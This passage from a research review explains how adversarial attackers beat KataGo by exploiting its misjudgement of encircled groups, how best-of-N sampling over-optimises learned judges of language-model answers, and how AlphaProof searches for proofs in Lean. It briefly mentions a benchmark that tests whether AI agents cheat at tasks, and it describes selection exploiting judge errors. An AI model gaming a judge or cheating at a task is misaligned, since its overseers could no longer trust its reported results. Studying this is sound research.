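The attacker won 96% of games against the modified program with 4,096 visits. KataGo is already far stronger than any human at that setting, and 10 million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The drop in the attacker's win rate from 97% to 82% is too large to be chance, but the further drop to 72% could be, because each of the two largest settings had only 50 games.

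Search also influenced which exploit the attacker learned. About 40% of the way through training, the attacker won by luring KataGo into forming a large group with few liberties, which the attacker could usually capture immediately. This worked consistently against the network alone but almost never against KataGo with 4,096 visits. The attacks that later succeeded against search generally left at least three moves between KataGo's last chance to save the ring and its capture.

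Two other attacks from the same period fit this pattern. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers and colleagues trained a similar attacker against a replica of AlphaZero. According to Wang and colleagues, the attacker won 90% of games when the replica played without search and 65% when it used 800 visits. They estimate that the replica played at least as well as a top-200 professional at 800 visits.

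In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan and colleagues altered positions instead of playing games. They added two moves that barely changed KataGo's estimate of its winning chances at 800 visits, but made it play badly with fewer than 50 visits. Wang and colleagues object that these positions are unrealistic, because the move history includes a seemingly poor move by KataGo on its previous turn.

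### What more search corrects

The falling win rate doesn't prove that KataGo judges rings better when it searches more. Wang and colleagues give three other possible explanations:

- The attacker predicts KataGo's moves as if KataGo didn't search, so its predictions get worse as KataGo searches more.
- The attacker trained against smaller searches, so a KataGo that searches much more is out of distribution for it.
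- KataGo may form fewer rings when it searches more. In the same way, someone who hates mushrooms is less likely to eat a poisonous one, however poor their judgement of mushrooms.

The attacker appears to lose some games because it predicts KataGo's moves poorly. In 50 games against KataGo at a million visits per move, the attacker lost nine, but in five of those it had reached a winning position and then made a mistake. When it modelled KataGo's search more fully, it found the correct move in all five. KataGo therefore fell into a losing position in at least 46 of the 50 games (92%), though the attacker won only 82%.

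To test KataGo's judgement separately, the team's Go expert chose ten positions from games that KataGo had lost with about 1,600 visits per move. In each position, KataGo had its last chance to win, and the right and wrong moves were fairly clear. The team then gave KataGo more visits in each position and checked whether it preferred a winning move. They later did the same with six positions in which the capture was only three moves away.

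| Visits | Correct in the ten positions | Correct in the six three-move traps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 5 |

These results are better evidence that search improves KataGo's judgement, because the attacker's skill and KataGo's tendency to form rings can't affect a fixed position. But correcting most of the errors took about 300 times the original search, even in traps three moves deep. In the one three-move trap that remained uncorrected, KataGo chose wrongly at 1 million visits and correctly at 2.5 million. The expert selected the positions by hand, so eight out of ten is not an estimate of how often search would help in general.

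The first ten positions came from an earlier version of the attacker, which had trained against KataGo at no more than 256 visits per move. The final version produced harder ones. Wang and colleagues took five positions from games in which it had beaten KataGo at a million visits per move. Given a billion visits in each position, KataGo still chose a losing move in all five. A billion visits is around 100 times as many as programs typically use in computer tournaments.

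One reason is that the final attacker set its traps further ahead. In 25 games that KataGo lost with about 1,600 visits, the capture came an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to win. In 25 games that it lost with 10 million visits, the average was 8.4 moves and the minimum was five. The two sets used different versions of the attacker, so the extra depth may come from the attacker's additional training as well as from KataGo's search. Selection may also contribute, because KataGo tends to win the games with shallow traps when it searches more, which leaves those games out of the sample of losses. Wang and colleagues think this effect is small, since the attacker won about three quarters of its games against KataGo with 10 million visits.

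A trap that is two moves deeper can be much harder to find. The network tends to rate the ring as safe until just before the capture, so lines that stop earlier give the search little warning. If there are four plausible moves each turn, looking two moves further takes about 16 times as many lines. Tree search has the same difficulty with deep traps in chess. Deep traps should be rare in ordinary games of Go, but the attacker has learned to build them.

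Wang and colleagues judge that search does make programs more robust, but that it "will not produce fully robust agents on its own".

### Training KataGo against the attack

Since search alone was not enough, KataGo's lead developer, David Wu, tried to correct the network. From December 2022, about one self-play game in 1,250 started from a position with a ring. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 400 games against KataGo using 1,600 visits. But after further training against the corrected networks, the attacker won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits and 17.5% when it used 100,000, still by capturing rings.

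Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, first attacked a KataGo network from December 2023 that had trained on ring positions for a year. One attacker used a new version of the ring and won 65% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. Another won 91% at 512 visits with a different trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. KataGo's line of play relies on recapturing, but that would repeat an earlier board position, which the rules forbid, and a dead group of the attacker's comes back to life. This second attack was much less effective against larger searches.

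Wu added both attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024. By May, the second attacker won none of 200 games against KataGo at 512 visits, and the first won 3% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained another attacker, which used a larger, oblong ring. It beat the May version of the network in 75% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits and 56% when it used 65,536.

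They also trained a more intensive defence of their own, starting from the 2022 network that Wang and colleagues had attacked. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. KataGo soon won more than 95% of its games against each attacker it had trained on, and it also beat the attackers from earlier rounds. But the attacker from the ninth round, which KataGo never trained against, won 59% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

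The most encouraging result for search came from two more attackers that Tseng and colleagues trained against the final version of KataGo, without access to the versions from earlier rounds. One won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 visits per move, but only 4% when it used 4,096. The other's win rate fell from 91% to 5%. The attackers used 600 visits per move, slightly more than KataGo's lower setting, but that doesn't fully explain their success, because they still won between 13% and 29% of games without any search.

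The first of these attackers, which won 81%, sets a shallow trap. It threatens to split KataGo's ring, KataGo connects the stones, and the attacker captures the whole ring on its next move. This may be why eight times as much search was enough to stop it. An equally large increase did far less against attackers whose traps take longer to close.

KataGo may still be vulnerable at 4,096 visits despite the 4% figure. The ninth-round attacker beat the same network when it searched with 65,536 visits, although the attacker had never trained against more than 512. An attacker's progress in training is also hard to predict. The original cyclic attacker improved little for a long time before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against large searches.

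### Robustness per unit of search

Tseng and colleagues propose measuring how quickly a program's win rate against an attacker rises as the program searches more. They call this inference-compute robustness. Their baseline is the program's performance against a copy of itself that always uses the same amount of search. The program isn't robust in this sense if it needs a larger increase in search to beat the attacker than to beat the copy.

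None of the defended programs were robust against their strongest attackers by this measure. They did fairly well against some other attackers, including the one whose win rate fell from 81% to 4%.

Converting the win rates to Elo points shows how large the differences are. The last column gives the average number of points KataGo gained against each attacker each time it doubled its search.

| KataGo network | Attacker | Attacker's win rate, by visits | Elo per doubling |
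| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2022 | Original cyclic attacker | 97% at 4,096; 72% at 10 million | about 40 |
| December 2023 | New ring attack | 65% at 4,096; 27% at 65,536 | about 70 |
| May 2024 | Oblong ring attack | 75% at 4,096; 56% at 65,536 | about 40 |
| After nine rounds | Ninth-round attacker | 59% at 4,096; 42% at 65,536 | about 30 |
| After nine rounds | First new attacker | 81% at 512; 4% at 4,096 | about 270 |
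| After nine rounds | Second new attacker | 91% at 512; 5% at 4,096 | about 300 |

Noam Brown's rule of thumb is that doubling a program's search adds about 120 Elo points against ordinary opponents. KataGo gained much less per doubling against the four attackers that still worked at high visit counts, and much more against the other two. The comparison is rough because each of KataGo's gains is estimated from only two win rates, and the benefit of doubling also shrinks in ordinary play as searches grow.

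If each doubling of search adds 40 Elo points, KataGo would need nearly 17 more doublings to cut the original attacker's win rate from 72% to 5%. A search of 10 million visits already takes about an hour, so after those doublings each move would take more than ten years. This estimate assumes that the trend continues well beyond anything tested, but it illustrates why such slow improvement offers little protection in practice.

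### Why the network misjudges rings

Tseng and colleagues argue that these programs fail to represent a feature that amateurs learn easily, even after training on many examples in which it decides the game. Their attackers varied the size and position of the ring and the shape of the stones inside it. Human players see these variations as the same problem, so someone who can beat one version can almost certainly beat the rest. The networks learned to handle the versions they had trained on but then lost to the next version.

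The network does, however, represent something about rings. Wang and colleagues compared its internal activity on boards with intact and broken rings, and found a clear difference in a few parts of one layer. Training on ring positions changed the same parts. The network seems to lack a general way to judge a ring's safety correctly in every version.

Wu has proposed that the blind spot arises from how KataGo's convolutional network judges whether a group is safe. Each layer combines information from neighbouring points, so the network may learn to pass information about liberties from stone to stone. On a ring, that information can travel all the way round and return to where it started. If the network doesn't distinguish liberties it has already counted from new ones, it will count them again. A ring with three liberties might then look as safe as a group with six or nine.

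Tseng and colleagues tested whether convolution caused the blind spot by training a Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimated that it played at the level of the best humans at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals at 65,536 visits. The program was still vulnerable to the cyclic attack. The original attacker, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After further training, the attacker won 78% of games at 65,536 visits.

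This result shows that convolution isn't necessary for the blind spot, but a transformer could also learn a local method of counting liberties if that worked well enough in its training games. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is responsible. A program that plays only against copies of itself may learn a way of judging groups that works in its own games but fails on rings. They don't rule out that a much deeper transformer or another design would avoid the problem. They also cite *ResTNet*, a 2024 paper in which a network combining convolution with a transformer was more robust on a set of ring positions but still vulnerable.

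Developers can sometimes correct a blind spot by computing the answer outside the network. Wang and colleagues note that Go programs still misjudge ladders, the long capturing sequences that AlphaGo Zero was slow to learn, even with thousands of visits per move. KataGo largely avoids the problem because a hand-written routine works out ladders and gives the network the result as an input. This only helps with known weaknesses. The researchers didn't know that Go programs misjudged rings until their attacker had learned to exploit the mistake.

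### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

The May 2024 network was the newest that Tseng and colleagues attacked. KataGo began releasing stronger and larger networks that month, but the researchers left them out because supporting them would have required extra engineering. Their results therefore don't establish how vulnerable later networks are.

Researchers still rely on KataGo's judgement. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) measures the tension in a position using KataGo's predictions of which player will own each point. The main analysis uses 100 visits per position, and a check on KataGo's self-play games found that the results changed little between 20 and 200 visits. However, a blind spot would also produce stable results. KataGo misjudged rings consistently at 1,600 visits, and its self-play games rarely contain them.

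*CheatBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents cheat at tasks, uses KataGo as an opponent in 20 Go positions from which the agent should be able to win. Its KataGo network has the same design as the two networks, from 2023 and 2024, that Tseng and colleagues attacked. The benchmark's designers checked the positions with repeated engine searches, which they say does not prove that the winning play is unique.

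## Language models that sample many answers and choose with a learned judge

When KataGo's search reached the end of a game, the rules of Go determined who had won. A language model answering a question usually has no such rule, so a system that samples many answers needs another way to pick one. Its performance can be described by coverage, the share of problems for which at least one of the n sampled answers is correct, and selection accuracy, the share for which the system returns a correct answer. Selection accuracy can't exceed coverage and is often far below it.

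### Coverage and majority voting

If each sample is independently correct with probability p, at least one of n samples is correct with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose p is 0.4, the model gives one particular wrong answer with probability 0.45, and the remaining 0.15 is spread thinly over many other wrong answers. Ten samples then include a correct answer 99.4% of the time, but majority voting converges on the most common wrong answer as the number of samples grows.

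| Samples | At least one is correct | Majority voting returns the correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 10 | 99.4% | about 43% |
| 100 | almost 100% | about 29% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | about 4% |

With ten samples, voting does slightly better than a single answer because the scattered mistakes rarely win. With more samples, the wrong answer's small lead decides the vote more often. If the two main probabilities were swapped, a vote among 1,000 samples would be right about 96% of the time. Voting removes errors that vary from sample to sample, but it can make a recurring error more likely to win. Similarly, averaging in a tree search removes only the independent part of the error in its evaluations.

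Over a whole benchmark, voting therefore levels off at the share of problems for which the model's most common answer is correct. Coverage keeps rising because it also counts problems that the model solves only once in a thousand attempts. At that rate, 1,000 samples include a correct answer 63% of the time, and 10,000 almost always do. In *Large Language Monkeys* (Bradley Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), the coverage of Llama 3 models on two sets of maths problems grew to over 95% with 10,000 samples, while majority voting and selection by a learned judge levelled off after several hundred.

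When a program can test every answer, as with code tests or proof checkers, higher coverage directly raises accuracy. Without such a test, higher coverage may mean little, because coverage also counts lucky guesses. On a question with four options, ten random guesses include the right one 94% of the time.

### Training a judge to choose

A learned judge might recognise a correct answer even when it is not the most common one. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) set the pattern for many later systems. The team collected 8,500 grade-school maths problems, a kind that GPT-3 models still often failed at the time. They fine-tuned one model to generate solutions, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, and marked each one by whether its final answer was correct. They then trained a second model, the judge, to predict these marks. At test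 time, the system sampled 100 solutions and returned the one the judge scored highest. With 6 billion parameters in each model, it slightly outperformed single answers from a fine-tuned model with 175 billion parameters.

The accuracy of the 6-billion-parameter system rose as the number of samples per problem increased to about 400, then fell. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the judge rates highly. Accuracy improved when several of the judge's top-rated solutions voted on the answer. With 3,200 samples, a vote among roughly the top 30 worked best. A wrong answer that appears in only one of those solutions loses the vote, but one that the generator often produces and the judge rates highly can still win.

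The judge did slightly better when it started from the generator's parameters than from those of the original pretrained model. The team suspects that this helped it understand the generator's solutions, so a common origin can help a judge as well as give it the same blind spots. A large generator with a small judge also did much better than a small generator with a large judge, which suggests that the judge often relied on rough cues instead of checking the reasoning. Its training allowed this because solutions with the right final answer counted as correct even if their reasoning was faulty.

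To study the decline systematically, researchers need to know the true quality of a great many answers, and human ratings are expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a large judge stand in for the humans. This "gold" judge compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team used 90% of these comparisons to train smaller judges, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then sampled n answers, selected the one a small judge preferred, and looked up its gold score. The average gain over an unselected answer fitted

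R = d(α − βd), where d = √(log n − (n − 1)/n)

Here d measures how far selection has moved the output away from what the model usually writes. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. α sets how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β sets how quickly the small judge's errors reduce the gain. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β).

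If α is 1 and β is 0.25, for example, the gain is 0.83 with 10 samples, peaks at 1.00 with about 150, and falls to 0.95 with 1,000 and 0.66 with 60,000. The decline is slow because d grows slowly with n. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 samples and then confirmed it with 60,000.

If the judge's score were the true quality plus independent noise, with both normally distributed, the chosen answer's score would overstate its quality (the optimizer's curse), but selection would not make the choice worse. As Gao and colleagues point out, a decline requires another kind of error. One possibility is a class of bad answers that the judge greatly overrates. The experiment may understate the problem, because the gold judge was also a GPT-3-style network, and any errors it shared with the small judges would go undetected.

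More training data makes a judge safer to select with, but the returns diminish quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, show that in a simplified model the gain from selection is at most

σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread of true quality among answers, K is the average amount by which selection may shift the output (d² in the previous formula), M is the number of comparisons in the judge's training data, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Drawing more samples raises K, but further sampling stops helping once the judge's training data becomes the limit. With p = 1, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises that limit by only 37%.

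Aouad and colleagues tested this by using a 70-billion-parameter judge as the gold standard and training judges of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on its preferences. The best gold score from selection closely followed the square root of log M, though log M fitted about as well for the smallest judge. The theory also implies that the number of samples worth drawing is roughly proportional to M.

### Judging unfinished solutions

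A judge has more influence if it is also used to choose which unfinished solutions to continue. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared best-of-N with beam search on 500 competition maths questions, using Google's PaLM 2-S* model. After each step, their judge predicted how likely the model was to reach the correct answer from there. They had first tried training a judge on human ratings of GPT-4's solutions, but even best-of-N easily exploited its errors, probably because PaLM's solutions differed from GPT-4's.

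Beam search did much better than best-of-N with small budgets, but its advantage shrank as budgets approached 256 samples, where it often did worse. Lookahead search, which simulates up to three further steps before scoring a partial solution, generally did worst for a given budget, partly because the simulations use up some of that budget.

The results depended on how hard a question was for the model, which Snell and colleagues measured by the model's success rate over 2,048 samples. On the easiest two fifths, beam search became less accurate as its budget grew. On the next two fifths, it consistently beat best-of-N, and on the hardest fifth no method made much progress. Search found some solutions that ended in repetitive steps with little content and others that had only one or two steps, and the judge had apparently overrated both kinds.

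This pattern makes sense if search both helps the model reach correct solutions it would rarely produce by chance and favours answers that the judge overrates. On easy questions the model needs little help, so the second effect dominates. Snell and colleagues chose the best method for each level of difficulty and roughly matched best-of-N with a quarter of the samples, not counting the compute needed to estimate difficulty.

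Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, tested how much the source of the scores matters. They ran beam search with three models of about 7 billion parameters on 5,975 questions from ten subjects. In one version, each model scored its own reasoning by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model. In the other, a separately trained judge scored the steps. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the beam width increased from one (no selection) to four.

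| Model | Scored by its own perplexity | Scored by the trained judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen | about 0 | +3.4 |
| Llama | −5.4 | +6.2 |
| Mistral | −3.9 | +8.9 |

The same model generated the proposals in both versions, so the difference in results came from the scoring. Search that relied entirely on the model's own probabilities either didn't help or made results worse. The trained judge had also learned from data about which steps were correct, so its advantage may come from that information as much as from its independence.

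Dalal and colleagues explain the losses with a formula for the largest useful number of candidates:

n = 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²)

where Δ is the difference in quality between the one right candidate and the wrong ones, and σ is the noise in the scores. If Δ is twice σ, the limit is about 8 candidates, and if it is three times σ, about 91. But this is only the point at which the best wrong candidate is expected to outscore the right one. In the same model, a random choice would be right once in n times, and the highest-scoring candidate is right more often than that. Equal noise therefore doesn't explain why Llama and Mistral got worse. A more likely cause is that perplexity systematically favours some wrong steps, such as fluent ones that lead nowhere.

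Larger reasoning models can have the same difficulty. In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025), wider beams sharply reduced the accuracy of R1 and QwQ-32B and did not help GPT-OSS-120B or Qwen3-32B. However, *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that beam search has a fundamental advantage over methods that only compare finished answers. The two findings are compatible if that advantage depends on how good the scores are.

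Experiments by Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, suggest that it also depends on what the judge predicts. They sampled answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and used a 7-billion-parameter judge trained on maths. The table shows percentage accuracy on three benchmarks. The last column is the average over these and two others, on olympiad problems and logic puzzles.

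| Method | MATH | ScienceQA | CommonsenseQA | Average of five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One sample | 70.6 | 56.0 | 35.1 | 47.9 |
| Majority vote among 25 | 76.5 | 63.4 | 46.6 | 56.2 |
| Vote among 25, weighted by the judge | 80.5 | 67.0 | 49.8 | 59.4 |
| Beam search, judge rates each step's correctness | 77.4 | 44.8 | 31.1 | 46.0 |
| Beam search, judge predicts eventual success | 80.1 | 64.8 | 49.9 | 58.7 |
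| Random acceptance of steps, then a vote | 81.1 | 70.3 | 54.5 | 63.1 |

Beam search guided by a judge of step correctness helped in maths, the subject the judge was trained on, but did worse than a single sample in science and common sense. A step can be correct without bringing the answer any closer, for example if it merely restates the question. The team then retrained the judge, also on maths, to predict eventual success. The retrained judge did far better in the other subjects, so unfamiliar material can't fully explain the first judge's failure there.

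In the best-performing method, the model proposes a next step and the system accepts it with a probability that increases with both judges' scores. After five rejections, the system picks one of the rejected steps at random, favouring higher scores. It builds five solutions this way and takes a vote. Fadeeva and colleagues attribute the improvement to using the scores without always choosing the highest-scoring step, which keeps the solutions varied and gives the judge's errors fewer chances to affect the answer.

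### When judging is easier than answering

A model can improve its answers by judging them itself if it is better at judging answers than at producing them. This is plausible for a Sudoku, where finding a solution may take a long search but checking one only requires reading the rows, columns and boxes. It is less plausible for an obscure historical date, because a model that doesn't know the date has little to check an answer against.

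Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this difference as the generation–verification gap: how much accuracy improves when a model filters or reweights its answers by its own verdicts. If a share p of the answers is correct, and the judge accepts a share t of the correct answers and f of the wrong ones, the accuracy among accepted answers is

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

With p = 0.4, t = 0.8 and f = 0.2, accuracy rises from 40% to 73%, a gap of 33 points.

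The gap nearly disappears if the judge makes the same mistakes as the generator. In the voting example, suppose the judge still accepts 80% of correct answers and only 10% of the scattered wrong ones, but accepts the common wrong answer 90% of the time. Accuracy among accepted answers is then 43%, a gap of three points. Someone who tested this judge only on the scattered mistakes would conclude that it accepts 10% of wrong answers, when it accepts 70% of the wrong answers this generator gives. Measuring shared errors therefore requires testing the judge on the generator's own answers and looking separately at the generator's most frequent mistakes.

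Song and colleagues found that the relative gap tended to grow with the computation used in pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. Models had practically no gap on factual questions, and only the largest had one on Sudoku. Models trained repeatedly on their own filtered answers stopped improving after a few rounds, and their answers became less diverse.

In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) compared training a model on its own verdicts with training it on true ones. They used logic puzzles in which each person either always lies or always tells the truth. Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model generated solutions and judged each one several times. They then trained it to prefer the solutions it had accepted, first on puzzles with two or three people and then on puzzles with four or five. The puzzles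 with six to eight people were harder than any it had trained on.

| Training | Accuracy with 2–3 people | Accuracy with 6–8 people | All puzzles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None on these puzzles | 62.0% | 10.3% | 31.0% |
| On its own verdicts | 76.2% | 20.6% | 44.8% |
| On true verdicts | 84.2% | 28.2% | 53.3% |

On the largest puzzles, the model's own verdicts produced 58% of the gain that true verdicts produced, compared with 64% on the smallest. The disadvantage of relying on its own judgement was therefore only slightly greater on unfamiliar sizes. However, larger puzzles follow the same rules, so they are only mildly out of distribution. Qi and colleagues describe the improvement out of distribution as limited, and the model still failed on four fifths of the largest puzzles.

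Model size made a large difference. A 12-billion-parameter model that revised its solutions after its own feedback reached 52.8% accuracy, compared with 53.6% with true verdicts. The same procedure brought no gain for a 1-billion-parameter model. On general maths problems, the 4-billion-parameter model improved only slightly, by 1.6 points on one benchmark, perhaps because free-form solutions are harder to judge. Qi and colleagues could not separate this explanation from the effect of changing the training questions.

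### Using confidence and agreement

Some systems avoid a separate judge by selecting the answer in which the model was most confident, measured by the probabilities it gave to each token. Kong, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling*, found that higher confidence can indicate a wrong answer on hard problems. Among programs that GPT-OSS-120B wrote for a coding benchmark, correct ones had higher average confidence overall. But on problems the model solved less than 20% of the time, wrong programs had the higher average (9.03 compared with 8.79). The programs with the highest confidence were also disproportionately wrong, which is especially harmful when a system picks the single highest-scoring answer.

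Their alternative rewards confidence near the end of the reasoning and penalises it near the beginning:

S = C(final) − α · C(initial)

The idea is that on a hard problem, a model that is certain from the start has probably not considered other approaches. Selecting by S raised accuracy on the coding benchmark from 65.7% for a single sample to 69.7%. Like Tian and colleagues' correction to the planner in Wall, this uses information that the model already contained but the original scoring rule did not use. A mistake would still score well if the model started unsure and ended certain about it.

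Agreement between samples is another signal. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, found that voting becomes much less accurate when the program that matches equivalent answers makes mistakes, because it can split the votes for the correct answer or add wrong answers to them. They trained a judge that takes the model's internal activity for all the candidate answers together as input. It improved best-of-64 accuracy on maths problems by up to 6% over strong alternatives. Such a judge learns from answers marked right or wrong, so unlike a simple vote, it could in principle learn when agreement is misleading.

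### Whether training widens what a model can reach

Selection can only return an answer that the model samples. Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, often with a reward for each correct final answer. Researchers disagree about how this training affects coverage. It could enable the model to solve new problems, or it could raise the probability of solutions that the model already produced occasionally.

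Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued for the second view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared models trained with reinforcement learning to their base models. The trained models solved more problems with one sample, but with enough samples, often dozens or hundreds, the base models caught up and overtook them. The base models also gave reasonably high probabilities to the trained models' solutions. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training had made the models more likely to use some approaches the base models already had, but had lost some others. Learning from a stronger model's solutions did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

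An invented example shows how each model can be better by a different measure. Suppose the base model solves every problem with probability 0.05, while the trained model solves 80% of problems with probability 0.9 and the rest never. With one sample per problem, the trained model's expected accuracy is 72% and the base model's is 5%. From 32 samples on, the base model has higher coverage, the expected share of problems solved at least once. Cobbe and colleagues had seen something similar in ordinary fine-tuning in 2021. As training continued, accuracy with one sample kept improving, but coverage with 100 samples peaked within the first few passes through the data and then fell.

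Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) replied in *ProRL* that earlier training had been too short and too narrow. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on maths, code, science and logic puzzles, with measures to keep it exploring. The trained model had higher coverage than its starting model over a wide range of sample counts, and it solved some problems that the starting model failed in every attempt. But failing all 256 attempts at a problem, for example, shows only that a model's success rate is probably below about 1.2%, so such a result can't distinguish a new ability from one that was very rare before training.

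Another reply is that some correct answers are lucky guesses. Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted a problem as solved only if the reasoning was also correct. By that measure, training raised coverage even at large sample counts. But they used a language model to grade the reasoning, so their result depends on a learned judge. Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, mainly examined the model from *ProRL*. They found that its training had made some new solutions reachable but had generally made more solutions unreachable.

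Much of the disagreement is about how rare a solution has to be before it counts as out of reach. A language model gives almost every text some probability, so search depends on whether a correct answer appears within the available number of samples. *ProRL* provides evidence that long and varied training can make correct answers appear within that number for more problems. The results of Yue and colleagues suggest that shorter training often doesn't, and the results of Wu and colleagues suggest that even long training can lose more solutions than it gains. When Qi and colleagues trained models on the models' own verdicts, accuracy with one sample sometimes improved while coverage with 32 samples stayed largely unchanged.

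The better model to sample from also depends on the selector. A perfect check can make full use of the base model's greater coverage, but a learned judge may waste much of it. Suppose one of 256 samples is correct, and the judge accepts it along with 5% of the wrong ones. The judge then accepts about 13 wrong answers and one right one, so a random choice among them is correct about 7% of the time.

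## Search checked by something outside the model

An external check, such as a proof checker or a program that runs the proposed solution, can replace a learned judge. If the check shows that a plan breaks a rule, the plan is faulty, even if the model gave it a high chance of working. Search can then find counterexamples that the model would have misjudged.

In terms of the four premises, an external check supplies true consequences and a correct judgement of them. The model still proposes the candidates, so the search may miss the consequence that matters. The result also depends on the problem statement. A system can prove a theorem that differs slightly from the one its users intended, or write a program that meets a badly written specification. If the check is perfect and the problem statement is right, the model's blind spots leave problems unsolved but don't produce wrong answers.

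### How AlphaProof searches for proofs

AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program, applies AlphaZero's method to mathematics. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how it searches for proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A proof in Lean starts from a goal, and the user applies tactics, small programs that each advance the proof by a logical step. For example, to prove "P and Q", a tactic can split the goal into proving P and proving Q. Once no goals remain, Lean's kernel checks the complete proof.

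AlphaProof's network has 3 billion parameters. It reads the current goals, proposes tactics and estimates how many more tactics the proof needs. The search uses nearly the same selection rule as AlphaZero, with a value of

Q(s,a) = γ^(−V(s,a) − 1)

where V is minus the estimated number of tactics remaining and γ is a constant below 1. If γ were 0.9, a goal one tactic from completion would have a value of 1, and a goal ten tactics away would have a value of 0.39.

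AlphaProof's search differs from AlphaZero's in three ways. There is no fixed list of legal moves, so the network samples a few tactics at each position and samples more if the search keeps returning there. When a goal splits into parts, AlphaProof has to prove all of them, so it favours the part that looks hardest. Because it never has to commit to a move, it keeps a single tree for the whole attempt. A wrong value estimate can delay a proof or prevent the search from finding it in time, but it can't make an invalid proof pass.

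AlphaProof trained on about 80 million Lean statements, which a language model had translated from about 1 million ordinary maths problems. It tried to prove or disprove them and learned from its successes. Many translations were wrong, but this did little harm in training, because a mistranslated statement is still a valid problem.

### Learning on variants of the problem

AlphaProof can continue training while working on a hard problem, whereas AlphaGo Zero's network stays fixed during play. A language model writes variants of the problem in Lean, such as simpler cases, generalisations and possible intermediate results, then writes further variants of the most promising ones, producing hundreds of thousands for each problem. AlphaProof trains a copy of its network on these variants and the original problem, using the same cycle of search and learning as before. Lean checks every proof,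 so the network learns only from correct ones.

This addresses a weakness that the external check doesn't fix, because each new proof changes what the network proposes. Hubert and colleagues tested it on problems from school competitions (miniF2F), past International Mathematical Olympiads (formal-imo, without geometry) and an undergraduate competition (PutnamBench). They measured computation in time on TPUs, Google's AI chips.

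| Computation per problem | miniF2F | formal-imo | PutnamBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search, 2 TPU minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Learning on variants, 50 TPU days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Learning on variants, 500 TPU days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

On the two harder sets, 360 times as much search solved about 11% more of the problems. Learning on variants solved another 15% to 17%, using 1,000 times as much computation as the longer search. The table has no results for ordinary search given 50 or 500 TPU days, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation rather than from learning.

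The gains also varied by subject. On formal-imo, AlphaProof with learning on variants solved 75.7% of the number theory problems and 72.6% of the algebra problems, but only 20.3% of the combinatorics problems. In a test on 50 olympiad problems, the translation model was also weakest in combinatorics, where a third of its translations were correct, compared with 81% in algebra. AlphaProof may therefore have had fewer realistic combinatorics problems to learn from, and although Lean could reject its failed proofs, it couldn't supply the missing ideas.

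At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest in the competition, after two to three days of learning on each. It missed the two combinatorics problems. Together with a separate program for geometry, it scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal.

Some of the problems asked for an answer as well as a proof. For these, a language model generated 500 candidate answers, and AlphaProof spent up to ten minutes trying to disprove each one. It refuted 99% of the wrong candidates for the first problem, 98% for the second and 7% for the sixth. A refutation is conclusive, but a candidate may survive only because it is hard to refute, as most of the wrong ones for the sixth problem evidently did.

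People first had to state the olympiad problems in Lean, and the experts' attempts to do this for one problem failed throughout the first day. Errors at this stage can make a valid proof useless. Hubert and colleagues found statements in the original miniF2F whose assumptions contradicted each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean would accept a proof of such a statement even though it would establish nothing about the intended problem.

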